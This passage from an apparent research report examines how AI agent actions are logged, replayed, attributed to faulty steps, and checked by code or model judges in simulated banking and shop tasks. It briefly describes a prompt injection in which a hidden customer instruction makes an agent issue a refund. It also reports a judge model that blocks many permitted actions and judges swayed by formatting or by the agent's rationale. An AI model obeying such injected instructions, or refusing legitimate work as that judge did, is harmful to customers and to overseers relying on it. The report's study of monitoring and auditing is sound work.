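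The choice of score can change how consistent an agent appears. *Replayable Financial Agents* uses unanimity, the share of cases in which all the runs agree. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the data task, with three runs per case, decisions were unanimous in 84% of cases and tool sequences in 26%. *DFAH-Bench*, apparently using the same runs, reports decision agreement of 94.7% and path agreement of 67.3%. Both pairs of figures are correct. They differ because a case in which two of the three tool sequences match counts as zero towards unanimity but as two thirds towards path agreement.

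Runs are also less likely to all agree as their number grows. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that independently picks one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 on each run. The chance that k runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. A vendor could therefore make an agent look more consistent by testing it fewer times.

Averages can also hide problems. Across 100 cases, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.625% for consistency on both decisions and paths, but the equal scores hid two discrepancies that cancelled out. In one case, all eight runs ended in "auto-fix", but in one run the agent never called the tool that applies the fix. In another, all eight paths were identical but one decision differed.

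In the second of those cases, the agent called the tool that applies a fix in all eight runs, yet seven of the recorded decisions were "quarantine". Khatchadourian does not discuss this mismatch, which the recording software may have caused. When the software could not find a decision in the model's text, it filled in the last label on the task's list, which was "quarantine" for the data task, and did not mark the entry as a guess.

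The same fault casts doubt on the 84% figure for Claude Sonnet 4. "Quarantine" was that model's most common decision in 49 of the 50 data cases, although the intended answers were spread much more evenly over the three labels. In the case that Khatchadourian examines most closely, a record with a negative price, the software allowed five turns, and all three runs consist of exactly five tool calls and end in "quarantine". The model may have run out of turns before it stated any decision, or it may have tended to choose "quarantine" out of caution. It is impossible to tell which from the surviving records.

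Two more faults affected the older logs. When a decision had changed between runs, the software rewrote that case's logs and put empty lists where the tool results should have been, so it lost the evidence in the cases that most needed explaining. It also recorded a temperature of zero for requests to Anthropic's models that had not specified a temperature. Anthropic's default is 1.0, so those runs probably included a lot of ordinary randomness, but a reader who had only the logs would have had no reason to doubt the recorded temperature. Khatchadourian discloses all of these faults.

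### The July 2026 re-runs

On 23 July 2026, Khatchadourian ran all 100 cases three times each on two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with better recording software. The new version saved the inputs and results of every tool call, and it treated an unreadable decision as missing instead of filling one in. This made it possible to compare full paths. A full path is the sequence

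((n₁, a₁, h(v₁)), …, (n_m, a_m, h(v_m)))

where n is the name of the tool, a is its inputs and h(v) is a hash of the value it returned.

Ten of the 600 runs lacked a valid record. Each of the ten belonged to a different group of three, and a comparison needs all three runs, so Khatchadourian excluded 30 runs and kept 570.

| Model | Groups of three runs | Decisions agree | Tool names agree | Full paths agree |
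|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96 of 100 | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 of 100 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

Even when all three decisions matched, the full path varied in about two-thirds of those cases. An auditor who looked only at decisions would have called both agents very consistent.

In one of the data cases, the agent running Claude Sonnet 5 had to handle a security that lacked its identifying code. In all three runs it called the same four tools in the same order and then escalated. The third tool searches for earlier fixes of similar problems. In run 1 the agent searched for "missing cusip ticker corporate_actions" and found nothing. In runs 2 and 3 it searched for "missing_cusip_ticker_lookup" and found an entry summarising 50 earlier cases, all resolved by escalation. The agent therefore had a precedent for escalating only in runs 2 and 3.

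This example makes a strong case for keeping the original trace. Suppose run 1 had been the real one and the bank had saved only its decision. An investigator who re-ran the case to see what evidence the agent had used would probably have found the 50 precedents and concluded that the agent had seen them in the original run. Interpretability might explain why the model was inclined towards both search terms, but the bank would first need to know which one the agent had used, and only the record of the original run contains that information.

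The low figures for full paths do not mean that half of the agents' work was unreliable. Each task has only three possible decisions but a vast number of possible paths, so decisions will nearly always agree more often. Exact comparison also counts trivial differences. In the missing-code case, the agent worded its reason for escalating differently each time, so full-path agreement was 1/3 even though runs 2 and 3 had found the same history. When Khatchadourian compared only the results the tools returned, agreement rose to 54% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 57% for Claude Sonnet 5, so some of the changes in the agents' requests evidently did not affect those results.

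The figures also do not show how repeatable these models could be, because the requests used the vendors' default sampling settings and ordinary randomness may account for much of the variation. In a separate test, Khatchadourian ran two smaller models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, on local hardware and had them work through a fixed sequence of four tools eight times per case. In every group with complete records, the decision, the final text and the full path were identical each time. This suggests that a bank could make behaviour much more repeatable by prescribing the steps, but the models and tasks also differed from those in the July re-runs, so the comparison cannot show which change made the difference.

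The July percentages are best treated as rough. The cases are artificial, and no independent expert has judged which decisions were right or which changes of path would matter to a bank. Claude Sonnet 5 had 44 usable groups on the data task, one short of the minimum that Khatchadourian had set beforehand, so he presents the results as descriptive. He has released only summary figures for these runs, so outsiders cannot check the search terms. The two papers also share some of their older records, so they cannot count as independent confirmation of each other. But the main finding, that agents can reach the same decision by different routes, needs only a few clear examples, and the older records that support it are public.

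### Calls missing from the record

These comparisons all assume that the records contain every call. On 6 September 2026, Khatchadourian tested what happens when they don't. He wrote eight small cases in which an agent checks whether two sums of money match closely enough, and ran each case three times on Qwen 3.5 and three times on Granite 4.1 3B, 48 runs in all. In four of the cases, the agent needed three tools to get the figures. In the other four, the instructions already contained the figures and the tools were optional, though both models still used at least one. Each time a model repeated a case, it made the same decision and followed the same full path.

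He then made two altered copies of each record, one without the first call and one without any calls. Agreement was still perfect, because identical lists stay identical when you remove the same entries from each. Agreement would have dropped if the calls had gone missing at random, but software faults often remove the same thing every time. For example, if a logger never recorded blocked requests, the agent's records would still look perfectly consistent.

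Khatchadourian compared three ways of detecting the missing calls. A check of the record's format accepted every altered copy, since a shortened or empty list is still valid. A check for the names of required tools flagged the 24 runs in which the tools were necessary and missed the 24 in which they were optional. The third method compared each record with a second one, written by the software that runs the tools as each call finished, before the main record existed. It flagged all 48 runs in both altered sets and raised no false alarms on the originals.

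An auditor therefore cannot treat consistency between runs as evidence that the records are complete. A list of required steps helps an auditor find omissions, but only of steps that somebody knew to require, and an agent's unexpected actions are often the ones an investigator cares about. Access to the model's weights would not recover the missing steps either, because the recording software failed to record them.

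The same computer process produced both records, so a fault that affected the whole process could remove a call from both. An action taken outside the recorded tools would not appear in either. Khatchadourian names a separately observed record as one of the next things to test. Outside records, such as a broker's statement, would avoid the shared fault, but they exist only for actions that reach the outside world and would not show which customer files an agent had read. The test also does not measure how often real logging software loses calls, since Khatchadourian removed them deliberately.

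A complete and consistent record can still describe a wrong decision. In one of the eight cases, the two sums differed by 2,000 cents, and the rule required the agent to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. Granite chose "investigate" in all three runs, so it scored perfectly on both kinds of agreement while breaking the rule every time. Khatchadourian found this afterwards by comparing the decisions with the rule. A line of ordinary code that checked the difference against the threshold would have caught the error on the first run.

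## Changing one step and re-running to find the cause of a failure

When an agent fails after forty steps, the trace may contain the step that caused the failure, but nothing marks it. Researchers call the search for that step "failure attribution". An investigator or a language model can read the trace and judge which step it was, but either way a lot of doubt remains. The investigator can get stronger evidence from counterfactual re-runs, which involve changing one step and letting the agent continue from there several times.

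### Reading a trace to find the faulty step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used test of failure attribution. The test contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. Three specialists spent 84 hours in total labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

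Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failed run into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. If a run contains several, they count only the earliest. The definition describes a re-run, but specialists applied it by reading and discussing the logs.

The researchers then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the labelled step. The best method showed the model one step at a time and found it in 14.2% of cases. That figure is an average over two sets of runs, each tested with and without the correct answer to the original question. Picking steps at random would have averaged 11.6%. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and the best method for that task was right 53.5% of the time.

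Incomplete traces explain some of these failures. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. They collected 220 new failures with traces that include the agents' inputs, tool logs and system settings. A model searching these traces found the labelled step 17% of the time with only the agents' outputs and 30% of the time with the full traces. Letting it re-run the system as well raised this to 33%.

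Methods have improved a great deal since 2025. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) reported finding the labelled step in 46.7% of the Who&When runs, the best result among the eleven methods compared. The method works backwards from the final answer, keeps the steps connected to it by handoffs between agents or by recurring distinctive names and numbers, and gives this shorter record to a language model. The model also had the correct answer to each question, which an investigator may not have. On a newer collection, where runs average 156 steps and the model had no correct answers to consult, the same method found 23.6% of the labelled steps and came within five steps of the label in 36% of runs.

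In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues had a small open model read each trace and looked for unusual patterns in the model's activations. On their test portion of Who&When, they found the step labelled as the error in 47.6% of the short runs and 34.5% of the long ones, without using the correct answers. The activations came from a model that read about the failure afterwards, so they are not evidence of what happened inside the agent.

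Better readers with a complete trace could still disagree about which step caused a failure, and each could be right by their own definition. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it at step 5. Zhang and colleagues would blame step 3 if correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame step 5, because until then the system could still have recovered.

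### High scores without reading the trace

On some tests of failure attribution, a method can score well by guessing from a step's position. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. In most of the failures, the agent gave up and handed the customer to a person while it could still have finished the task. No step had made success impossible, so by convention the failure is attributed to the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. Always choosing the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of these runs.

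Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to check which failed runs had a turning point, a step after which the run could no longer be rescued. After each step of 596 failed runs, they tested whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the state the task required. Only 66 runs, or 11%, had a turning point. It tended to come near the middle of the run, but guessing its location by position did little better than chance.

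The criticism applies much less to Who&When, where the best position rule scores 12% on the long runs and 16% on the short ones. But the best method in the original study found only 8.8% of the labelled steps in the long runs, so always naming the last step would have beaten it. Methods from 2026 score well above that level.

A low score can also come from a disagreement over definitions. One language model found 41% of the labelled steps in a set of airline runs. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to count the point of giving up as the decisive step, its score rose to 85%. It had apparently been looking for an earlier mistake, as many investigators would.

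Newer tests often insert an error into a run deliberately so that the faulty step is known, but the insertion can leave clues to its location. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program to check each step's reasoning separately. It found between 95% and 100% of the inserted errors in two agent systems. In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Language models trained on these examples scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error. A firm that bought such a model to investigate incidents could easily take its high test score as evidence that it can follow a trace.

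### Rubrics, feature scores and activations

Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-5 check traces for six kinds of fault, rather than look for the single step that caused a failure. In 50 airline tasks, GPT-5 marked inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of the failed runs and 19.4% of the successful ones, so failed runs were 2.7 times as likely to show it. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others.

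Those percentages come from very few runs. They are consistent with 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but elsewhere the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. In the second set of tasks, only two of 33 runs succeeded, too few for a meaningful comparison with the failures. The study also had no independent labels for checking whether GPT-5 had found the right faults.

Chaduvula and colleagues found that feature attribution, which scores each input's influence, could not locate faults in a particular run, and the design of their test helps explain why. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no marks from the rubric, trained a simple statistical model to predict success from them, and calculated how much each mark contributed to the predictions. The six marks contain no information about steps, so the scores could not have located a faulty one. The comparison shows that a full trace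 is more useful than six marks for diagnosing one run, which is to be expected. It gives no reason to prefer traces to methods that examine a model's internals, because the study did not test any such methods.

Naagarajan and Streif tested such a method. They recorded the agent's activations just before each action and measured how far these were from the average in successful runs. They then estimated how often a randomly chosen failure would look more abnormal than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 50%. The activations gave 79%, the length of the transcript 64% and a comparison of the transcript's wording 55%. Internals can therefore help someone with access to the weights decide which runs to investigate. They were less useful for finding the step where a run failed. On the three sets where most failures involved the agent giving up, the step with the most abnormal activations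 matched the labelled step in 12% to 53% of cases. Since most of those labels were set by convention, this is only weak evidence against the method.

All of these methods look for patterns that accompany failure. An agent that loses track of its task may fail because it lost track, or the task may be so hard that the agent loses track and also fails for some other reason. Telling these apart requires changing what the agent does and re-running it to see whether it still fails.

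### Resampling one decision

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents open-source software for this kind of experiment. It treats a run as a causal model, meaning a description of which parts of the run depend on which others:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The letters s, a and o again stand for state, action and observation, but here the state includes only the model's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. The outcome y is a score between 0 and 1. If an investigator changes one state, action or observation and re-runs everything after it, any systematic difference in y is an effect of that change.

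The basic experiment redraws a single decision:

1. Restore the state before step k, with every earlier action and result as it was.
2. Call the same model again to get a new decision at step k.
3. Let the agent continue to the end and make all its later decisions afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and count the bad outcomes.
5. Compare the result with the original run and calculate the margin of error.

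Redrawing an early decision complicates the experiment because it also redraws all the later ones. In a simplified version of the invented bank transfer, the agent makes three decisions, and the original run ended with a release. Suppose the choice of search doesn't affect the release, and the agent proposes a release 40% of the time when it decides afresh.

| Decision redrawn | Releases in 100 runs | Change from the original |
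|---|---|---|
| Which name to search on the sanctions list | 40 | 60 fewer |
| Whether to propose a release | 40 | 60 fewer |
| How to word the rationale | 100 | None |

Redrawing the search also makes the agent decide again what to propose, which is the only reason the search appears to matter as much as the proposal. Shah therefore selects the last step that still has a clear effect when redrawn, and calls it the point of commitment. Here that step is the proposal, because once the agent has made it, a new rationale cannot prevent the release.

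The step that carries out a harmful action may come after the step that commits the agent to it. In Shah's example, a customer sends a support agent a message with a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and sends a confirmation. The tool call is the most conspicuous line in the trace, but it follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier.

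Redrawing can find only decisions that might have gone differently. If the hidden instruction works every time, the agent will issue the refund again wherever the investigator restarts it, so no step will show an effect. The investigator then has to change the customer's message. Shah's software can do this by editing the agent's context. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result or switch to another model from a chosen step onwards.

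### Sharing the blame between two steps

Some failures require two mistakes. For example, an agent might misread a customer's limit and also skip the check that would have caught the error. The second mistake is then the point of commitment, because resampling that step still prevents the failure in some runs. But reporting only that step leaves out the first mistake, which also contributed to the failure.

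Shah divides the blame among the steps with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For each step, the formula measures how much the chance of failure rises when the investigator holds that step at its original action instead of redrawing it. This increase depends on which other steps are already held, so the formula averages it over every order in which the steps could be held.

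Suppose both steps went wrong in the original run. Each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, independently of the other, and the task fails only if both go wrong. The chance of failure is then:

| Steps held at their original actions | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only the first | 0.3 |
| Only the second | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Holding both steps raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 1, so the total effect to divide is 0.91. If the investigator holds the first step before the second, it adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. If the investigator holds it after the second, it adds 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The first step's share is the average, (0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455. The second step gets the same share by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to 0.91.

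In the basic experiment, by contrast, redrawing the first step would also redraw the second, so it would lower the chance of failure by 0.91. Redrawing only the second would lower it by 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total possible reduction.

Shah tested the software on an artificial problem of this kind, with a third step that had no influence. The software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about zero for the third. Before rounding, the estimates added up to 0.909, almost exactly the correct total. This is good evidence that the software calculates correctly, but the problem was a small simulation whose causes Shah had written in advance. No one has yet tested whether the method finds the right steps in the long, messy runs of real agents.

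Shapley values are hard to apply to real agents for two reasons. First, the number of combinations doubles with every extra step, so an exact calculation for a 44-step run would need more than 17 trillion combinations. Shah's software instead estimates the values from a sample of orderings of the steps. Second, holding a later step fixed may make no sense once an earlier one has changed. For example, if the agent decides to reject a refund when it is re-run, forcing it to make the original refund call creates a run that would hardly ever occur.

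### Repairing a run with one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses re-runs to test how well language models diagnose failures. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders, email customers and correct stock levels. Code compares the shop's final state with the correct result, so no person or model has to judge whether a run succeeded.

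A diagnosing model receives the complete trace of a failed run and is told only that the run failed. It must choose one step and propose one action to replace the agent's. The software rebuilds the shop as it was before that step by repeating every earlier action, and stops if any result differs from the recorded one. It then carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues on its own. The software removes or shortens any free text in the replacement, so the diagnosing model cannot use it to give the agent advice.

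Some runs would succeed on a second try without any help. To allow for this, Canale and Soulis borrow the idea of a placebo from medicine. They restart the agent from the same step with its own original action and see how often it recovers. With five continuations of each kind, the score for replacing the action aₜ with a′ at step t is

score = (successes with a′) / 5 − (successes with aₜ) / 5

The result is given in percentage points, corrected for runs that succeed after a restart alone. This correction matters a lot because agents restarted at random steps with the original action succeeded 27.7% of the time. A test without it would have credited those successes to the diagnosis.

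The main test evaluated 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points with a margin of error of about 12 points, and the lowest score was 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant once Canale and Soulis allowed for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model, and some of these may have needed more than one correction.

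In one run of 44 steps, the agent handled a complaint about late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed these repairs:

| Step and replacement | Models | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
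| 34: look up a certain order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42: change a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The diagnosis proposed at step 42 made things worse. The results also suggest that a change at either step 34 or step 43 could have saved the run. Canale and Soulis accept this, and say that their score measures whether an intervention works, not where the problem began. An agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40 could succeed after a correction at either step. A bank that wants to prevent a repeat would need to know about both.

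Naming the last step is much less effective under this scoring. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. Agreement with other models was also a poor predictor of success at repairing runs. GPT-6 Astra picked the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked eighth at repair.

Five models also acted as live supervisors. They received recorded runs step by step, without the outcomes, and could replace one action per run. Each irreversible action was shown to them before it took effect. Four of the five were also in the main test, so Canale and Soulis could compare the two skills on the same 62 failures.

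GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when diagnosing failures afterwards and 30.6 when trying to prevent them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It tended to intervene early by making the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two roles, so the evidence that a model can be better at diagnosing failures than at preventing them comes from one model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with public weights, was one of the two best supervisors, so live supervision may not require the largest models.

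### Causes without a mechanism

These experiments establish causes in the ordinary scientific sense. If an agent succeeds far more often after a changed action than after the original one, and everything before that step was identical, the change caused the improvement. We can conclude this without examining the model's weights, just as a drug trial can show that a medicine works before anyone understands how. The same reasoning applies to changed inputs, such as deleting the remark that the client hates delays. Repeating the runs also removes the need to assume that the system behaves the same way every time.

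To restart an agent at step 34, an investigator needs a trace that includes the exact text the model received, the descriptions of its tools and the state of the systems it was working on. The published record of the PocketOS deletion contains none of these for the earlier steps. A trace that looks complete may still be insufficient for a re-run, for instance if it shows a customer's current balance but not the balance at the time of the decision.

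The most obvious obstacle to re-running is that some tools take actions that can't be undone. Canale and Soulis could rebuild the simulated shop as often as they liked because it existed only in a computer's memory. Shah used imitation tools and excludes real ones that change the outside world. A bank can't send €48,000 again to see what happens next, so it would have to build a copy of its payment system and customer records. The copy would have to respond like the original, because a missing file or an unusual error message could change the agent's behavior.

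Re-runs also take a lot of compute. The ReplayRCA study used 66,074 language model calls and 822 million input tokens, including development and pilot tests. Investigating one incident would take far less, but a few runs prove little about a single case. In the example above, looking up the right order at step 34 led to three successes in five runs, compared with none in five with the original action. If the lookup made no difference, three successes among ten runs would still all fall in the same group of five about one time in six.

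Rare failures are even harder to explain by re-running. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried the task again and from which it seldom recovered after a restart. In 210 attempts by a stronger agent, they found three candidates, and the agent succeeded in most restarts of each one. A serious incident may well be a one-off of this kind. Re-running it could show that the agent usually behaves well from the same starting point, which is useful but does not explain why it failed in the incident.

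Re-running a case also requires the original model, which may have changed or become unavailable. Canale and Soulis could hold the version constant for models with public weights, but not for models they accessed through a vendor. If a dispute reaches a court two years after a decision, the vendor may have retired the model. Re-running the case on its successor would produce evidence about the successor, not about the model that made the decision. A firm that expects to need such tests would have to run them soon after an incident or use a model whose weights it can keep.

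Even a perfect re-run doesn't show why the model responds to an input as it does. If deleting the remark about delays makes releases much rarer, the model may have treated the remark as an instruction to hurry, or as a sign that this was a valued customer who deserved trust. Other remarks about urgency should have the same effect if the first explanation is right, and praise for the customer should if the second is. An investigator can test both explanations by rewriting the remark and running the case again, but can only test the wordings they think of.

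## Permission checks in a simulated bank

Unlike a re-run, which helps to explain a past failure, a permission check can prevent one. The trace usually records the result in a few words, such as "check passed". How much this proves depends on whether the checker was fixed code that applies a written rule or a second model that reads the policy and the proposed action and returns a verdict. Engineers often call such a model a judge.

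In the invented €48,000 transfer, the bank used fixed code to check the release, but it could instead have sent the whole file to a judge and asked whether the release complied with the bank's policy. Either way, an auditor who reads "check passed" needs answers to four questions.

| Question | Rule run by code | Verdict from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule ran? | The stored code and its version settle this | The trace can hold the policy text and the model version, but not how the model applied the policy |
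| Were the inputs true? | The trace holds the values, but an outside source has to confirm them | The same, and the input may also contain the agent's arguments for the action |
| Did the check cover the action? | Only if somebody wrote a rule for that kind of action | A judge can assess actions nobody foresaw, if the software sends them to it |
| Could it stop the action? | Only if the software waits for the result and acts on it | The same |

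The best argument for judges is that they can apply rules that are hard to turn into code, such as "hold payments that look suspicious." A bank's policy contains many rules like that. Whether a judge's verdict has any effect depends entirely on the surrounding software. At PocketOS, no software was in place to block the agent's deletion request, so even a perfect verdict would have had no effect.

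### Committing to a rule in advance

An auditor also needs to know that nobody changed the rule after seeing the result. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) describe how a decision-maker can prove this. Their goal is procedural regularity, the consistent application of an announced set of rules in each case. Their main tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string reveals nothing about the file, but if the owner later releases the file with a matching key, anyone can verify that the file hasn't changed.

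For the bank's transfer limit, the method would work like this:

1. Before handling any payments, the bank publishes a commitment to the code of its limit check.
2. For each payment, it publishes a commitment to the inputs (the amount, the limit and any approval) and another to the outcome.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes mathematically that the committed code, run on the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome. The proof reveals none of the three.
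4. If a customer sues, a court can order the bank to open the commitments and compare the contents with what it published.

Customers who never see the rule can still tell that the bank used the same one for everybody, because the commitment to the code stays the same. Kroll and colleagues warn that a consistently applied rule may still be bad policy, and that proving a program matches its specification doesn't show that the specification is lawful or sensible. The proof also doesn't show that the inputs are correct. If a clerk had typed a limit of €250,000 instead of €25,000, the bank could still prove that it had applied its rule correctly.

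The method works only partly for a judge, and one problem is randomness. Kroll and colleagues point out that someone who controls a program with random choices can rerun it until it gives the outcome they want. A bank could resubmit a blocked payment until the judge allowed it, then log only the last verdict. They propose deriving all the random choices from one recorded seed that the decision-maker can't influence. A bank that ran its own judge could commit to the weights, the instructions and such a seed, and use one of the reproducible serving methods developed since 2025. It could then prove that this model returned this verdict on this input.

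Even so, the committed "rule" would be billions of numbers. The proof would show that the bank used the same judge for every customer, but not that the judge followed the sentence about transfer limits. Kroll and colleagues noted in 2017 that machine-learned rules can emerge "in ways that no human can explain". A bank that rents its judge from a vendor can't commit to the weights.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest that in software development the model may reach its result by any route, but people must fix the conditions for accepting that result before the model starts, and those conditions must not vary with the model's work. The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements. A check on the transfer limit would satisfy it, but a judge whose verdict changes from one call to the next would bring back the variation that the acceptance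 conditions are supposed to limit.

### Three versions of the same bank

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian tested judges in a simulated bank where an agent helps customers with tasks such as referrals and account changes. A second model plays the customer. The environment has 97 tasks and 698 policy documents, and in the main test the agent received the documents relevant to its task. Khatchadourian ran the agent in three versions:

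- With structural checks only, code confirmed that the tool call was well formed, that the tool carried a label saying whether it changes data, and that a policy text was present. It did not test whether the action followed the policy.
- With a generative judge, the agent's own model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also read each action that would change data and wrote a verdict in a fixed format.
- With a typed-choice judge, a commercial model called Jev did the same job by choosing one of the permitted verdicts and giving a probability for each.

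Both judges had the policy, the conversation, the tool results, the proposed action and the agent's stated rationale. They were told to answer "block" if the evidence established a reason to refuse, "review" if necessary evidence was missing, and "allow" otherwise. In this experiment, both "block" and "review" held the action back and sent the agent a generic message, and "review" did not involve a person. The agent could then make two more proposals, and a third denial ended the run.

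Khatchadourian scheduled 1,080 runs, of which 1,033 produced a usable outcome. The main test accounted for 810 of the scheduled runs, with three attempts at each of 90 tasks in each version.

| Version | Tasks completed | Runs with a known outcome | Completion rate | Unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks only | 121 | 260 | 46.5% | 10 |
| Generative judge | 81 | 263 | 30.8% | 7 |
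| Typed-choice judge | 70 | 263 | 26.6% | 7 |

The unknown outcomes ruled out the statistical test that Khatchadourian had planned, but they can't change the order in this table. Even if all seven unknown runs with the typed-choice judge had succeeded, its total would be 77, still below 81. Structural checks also came first in the other 270 runs, which used a different model or made the agent search for its own documents.

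These figures measure how much work the agents finished, not how safely they worked. The completion rate can fall when a judge correctly stops a forbidden action or when it refuses a legitimate request. We can't tell these cases apart from the results because nobody independently labelled the actions as right or wrong. Outsiders can't tell them apart either, because Khatchadourian has not released the banking data.

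In many cases the judge never received the action, because the software did not send it any input longer than 90,000 bytes and recorded the result as a review.

| | Generative judge | Typed-choice judge |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that required a verdict | 916 | 864 |
| Too long to send | 259 | 222 |
| Answers returned | 656 | 641 |
| Valid verdicts | 644 | 638 |
| Valid verdicts as a share of answers | 98.2% | 99.5% |
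| Valid verdicts as a share of all actions | 70.3% | 73.8% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 99.5% while more than a quarter of the actions went unjudged. The length limit probably also explains much of the unfinished work. With the generative judge, 71 runs ended after a third denial, and the limit caused every denial in 67 of them. With the typed-choice judge, 108 runs ended this way, and the limit caused every denial in 57. Some of those runs might have failed anyway, and Khatchadourian can't say how many would have succeeded with a larger limit.

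The software rejected three typed-choice answers and recorded a review because their probabilities added up to 0.99 instead of 1. A trace therefore needs separate entries for "the judge asked for review", "the judge's answer was unreadable" and "no judge read this". All three hold the action back, but they need different fixes.

The judges assessed only the agent's changes to data, not what it looked up or told the customer. If the agent had revealed an account balance to an impostor, the judges would not have assessed that disclosure.

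### Consistent verdicts and the written rule

To check whether the judges followed the policy, Khatchadourian wrote 108 test situations with known answers. They covered six topics, including proof of identity, changes of email address and the expiry of referral offers. Each scenario had a permitted, a forbidden and an incomplete version, and each judge assessed every version three times.

In one scenario, a customer wants a link for referring others to a business credit card. The policy ended new referrals on 15 September 2025, and the customer meets every other condition. The scenario's three versions differ only in the result of a tool that reports the date. The right verdict is "allow" if the tool reports 13 September, "block" if it reports 17 September, and "review" if it reports that the time is unavailable.

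| Result | Generative judge | Typed-choice judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of repeats with the most common verdict | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the written rule | 261 of 316 (82.6%) | 175 of 321 (54.5%) |
| Situations with a wrong verdict all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Permitted actions allowed | 106 of 106 | 67 of 107 |
| Forbidden actions allowed | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Actions with missing evidence allowed | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

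The typed-choice judge was the more consistent of the two but the less accurate. A bank that tested only by repeating requests would have wrongly chosen it, as would a bank that counted only approvals of forbidden actions, because it made none. However, it blocked 40 permitted actions and allowed a third of the actions that lacked necessary evidence.

Some mismatches would have made no immediate difference, because "block" and "review" both stop the action. If we count only whether each verdict correctly allowed or stopped the action, the generative judge was right 97% of the time and the typed-choice judge 76%. But the distinction between "block" and "review" would matter in a real bank, where a reviewer could look up a missing date, while a block would turn the customer away. The typed-choice judge answered "review" in only two of the 108 cases where evidence was missing.

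Khatchadourian wrote the rules and the right answers himself, and no independent expert has checked them. The situations are also too artificial to show how often either judge would err with real customers. In a case like the referral offer, though, anyone can spot a wrong verdict by comparing the date with the cut-off.

The judges' verdicts also changed with formatting that has nothing to do with policy. Khatchadourian varied only the field order and spacing of the recorded tool calls in situations from the banking runs. After allowing for each judge's ordinary variation, this changed the typed-choice judge's verdicts more often than the generative judge's, by about 8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 17.5. Ordinary code that reads each field by name gives the same answer whatever the field order.

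How well a judge follows written criteria varies greatly between models. In *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its reasoning mode off approved 14.4% of requests that the criteria clearly ruled out, while GPT-6.1-Sol approved none.

### The expired referral and the agent's rationale

A judge that reads the agent's rationale may give weight to the agent's case for the action. Khatchadourian tested this on a referral task in which both judges had allowed a questionable action. At each of two moments in the task, he varied the date (missing, before the offer expired, or after) and whether the agent's rationale was included. Each judge assessed every combination ten times, which made 240 requests.

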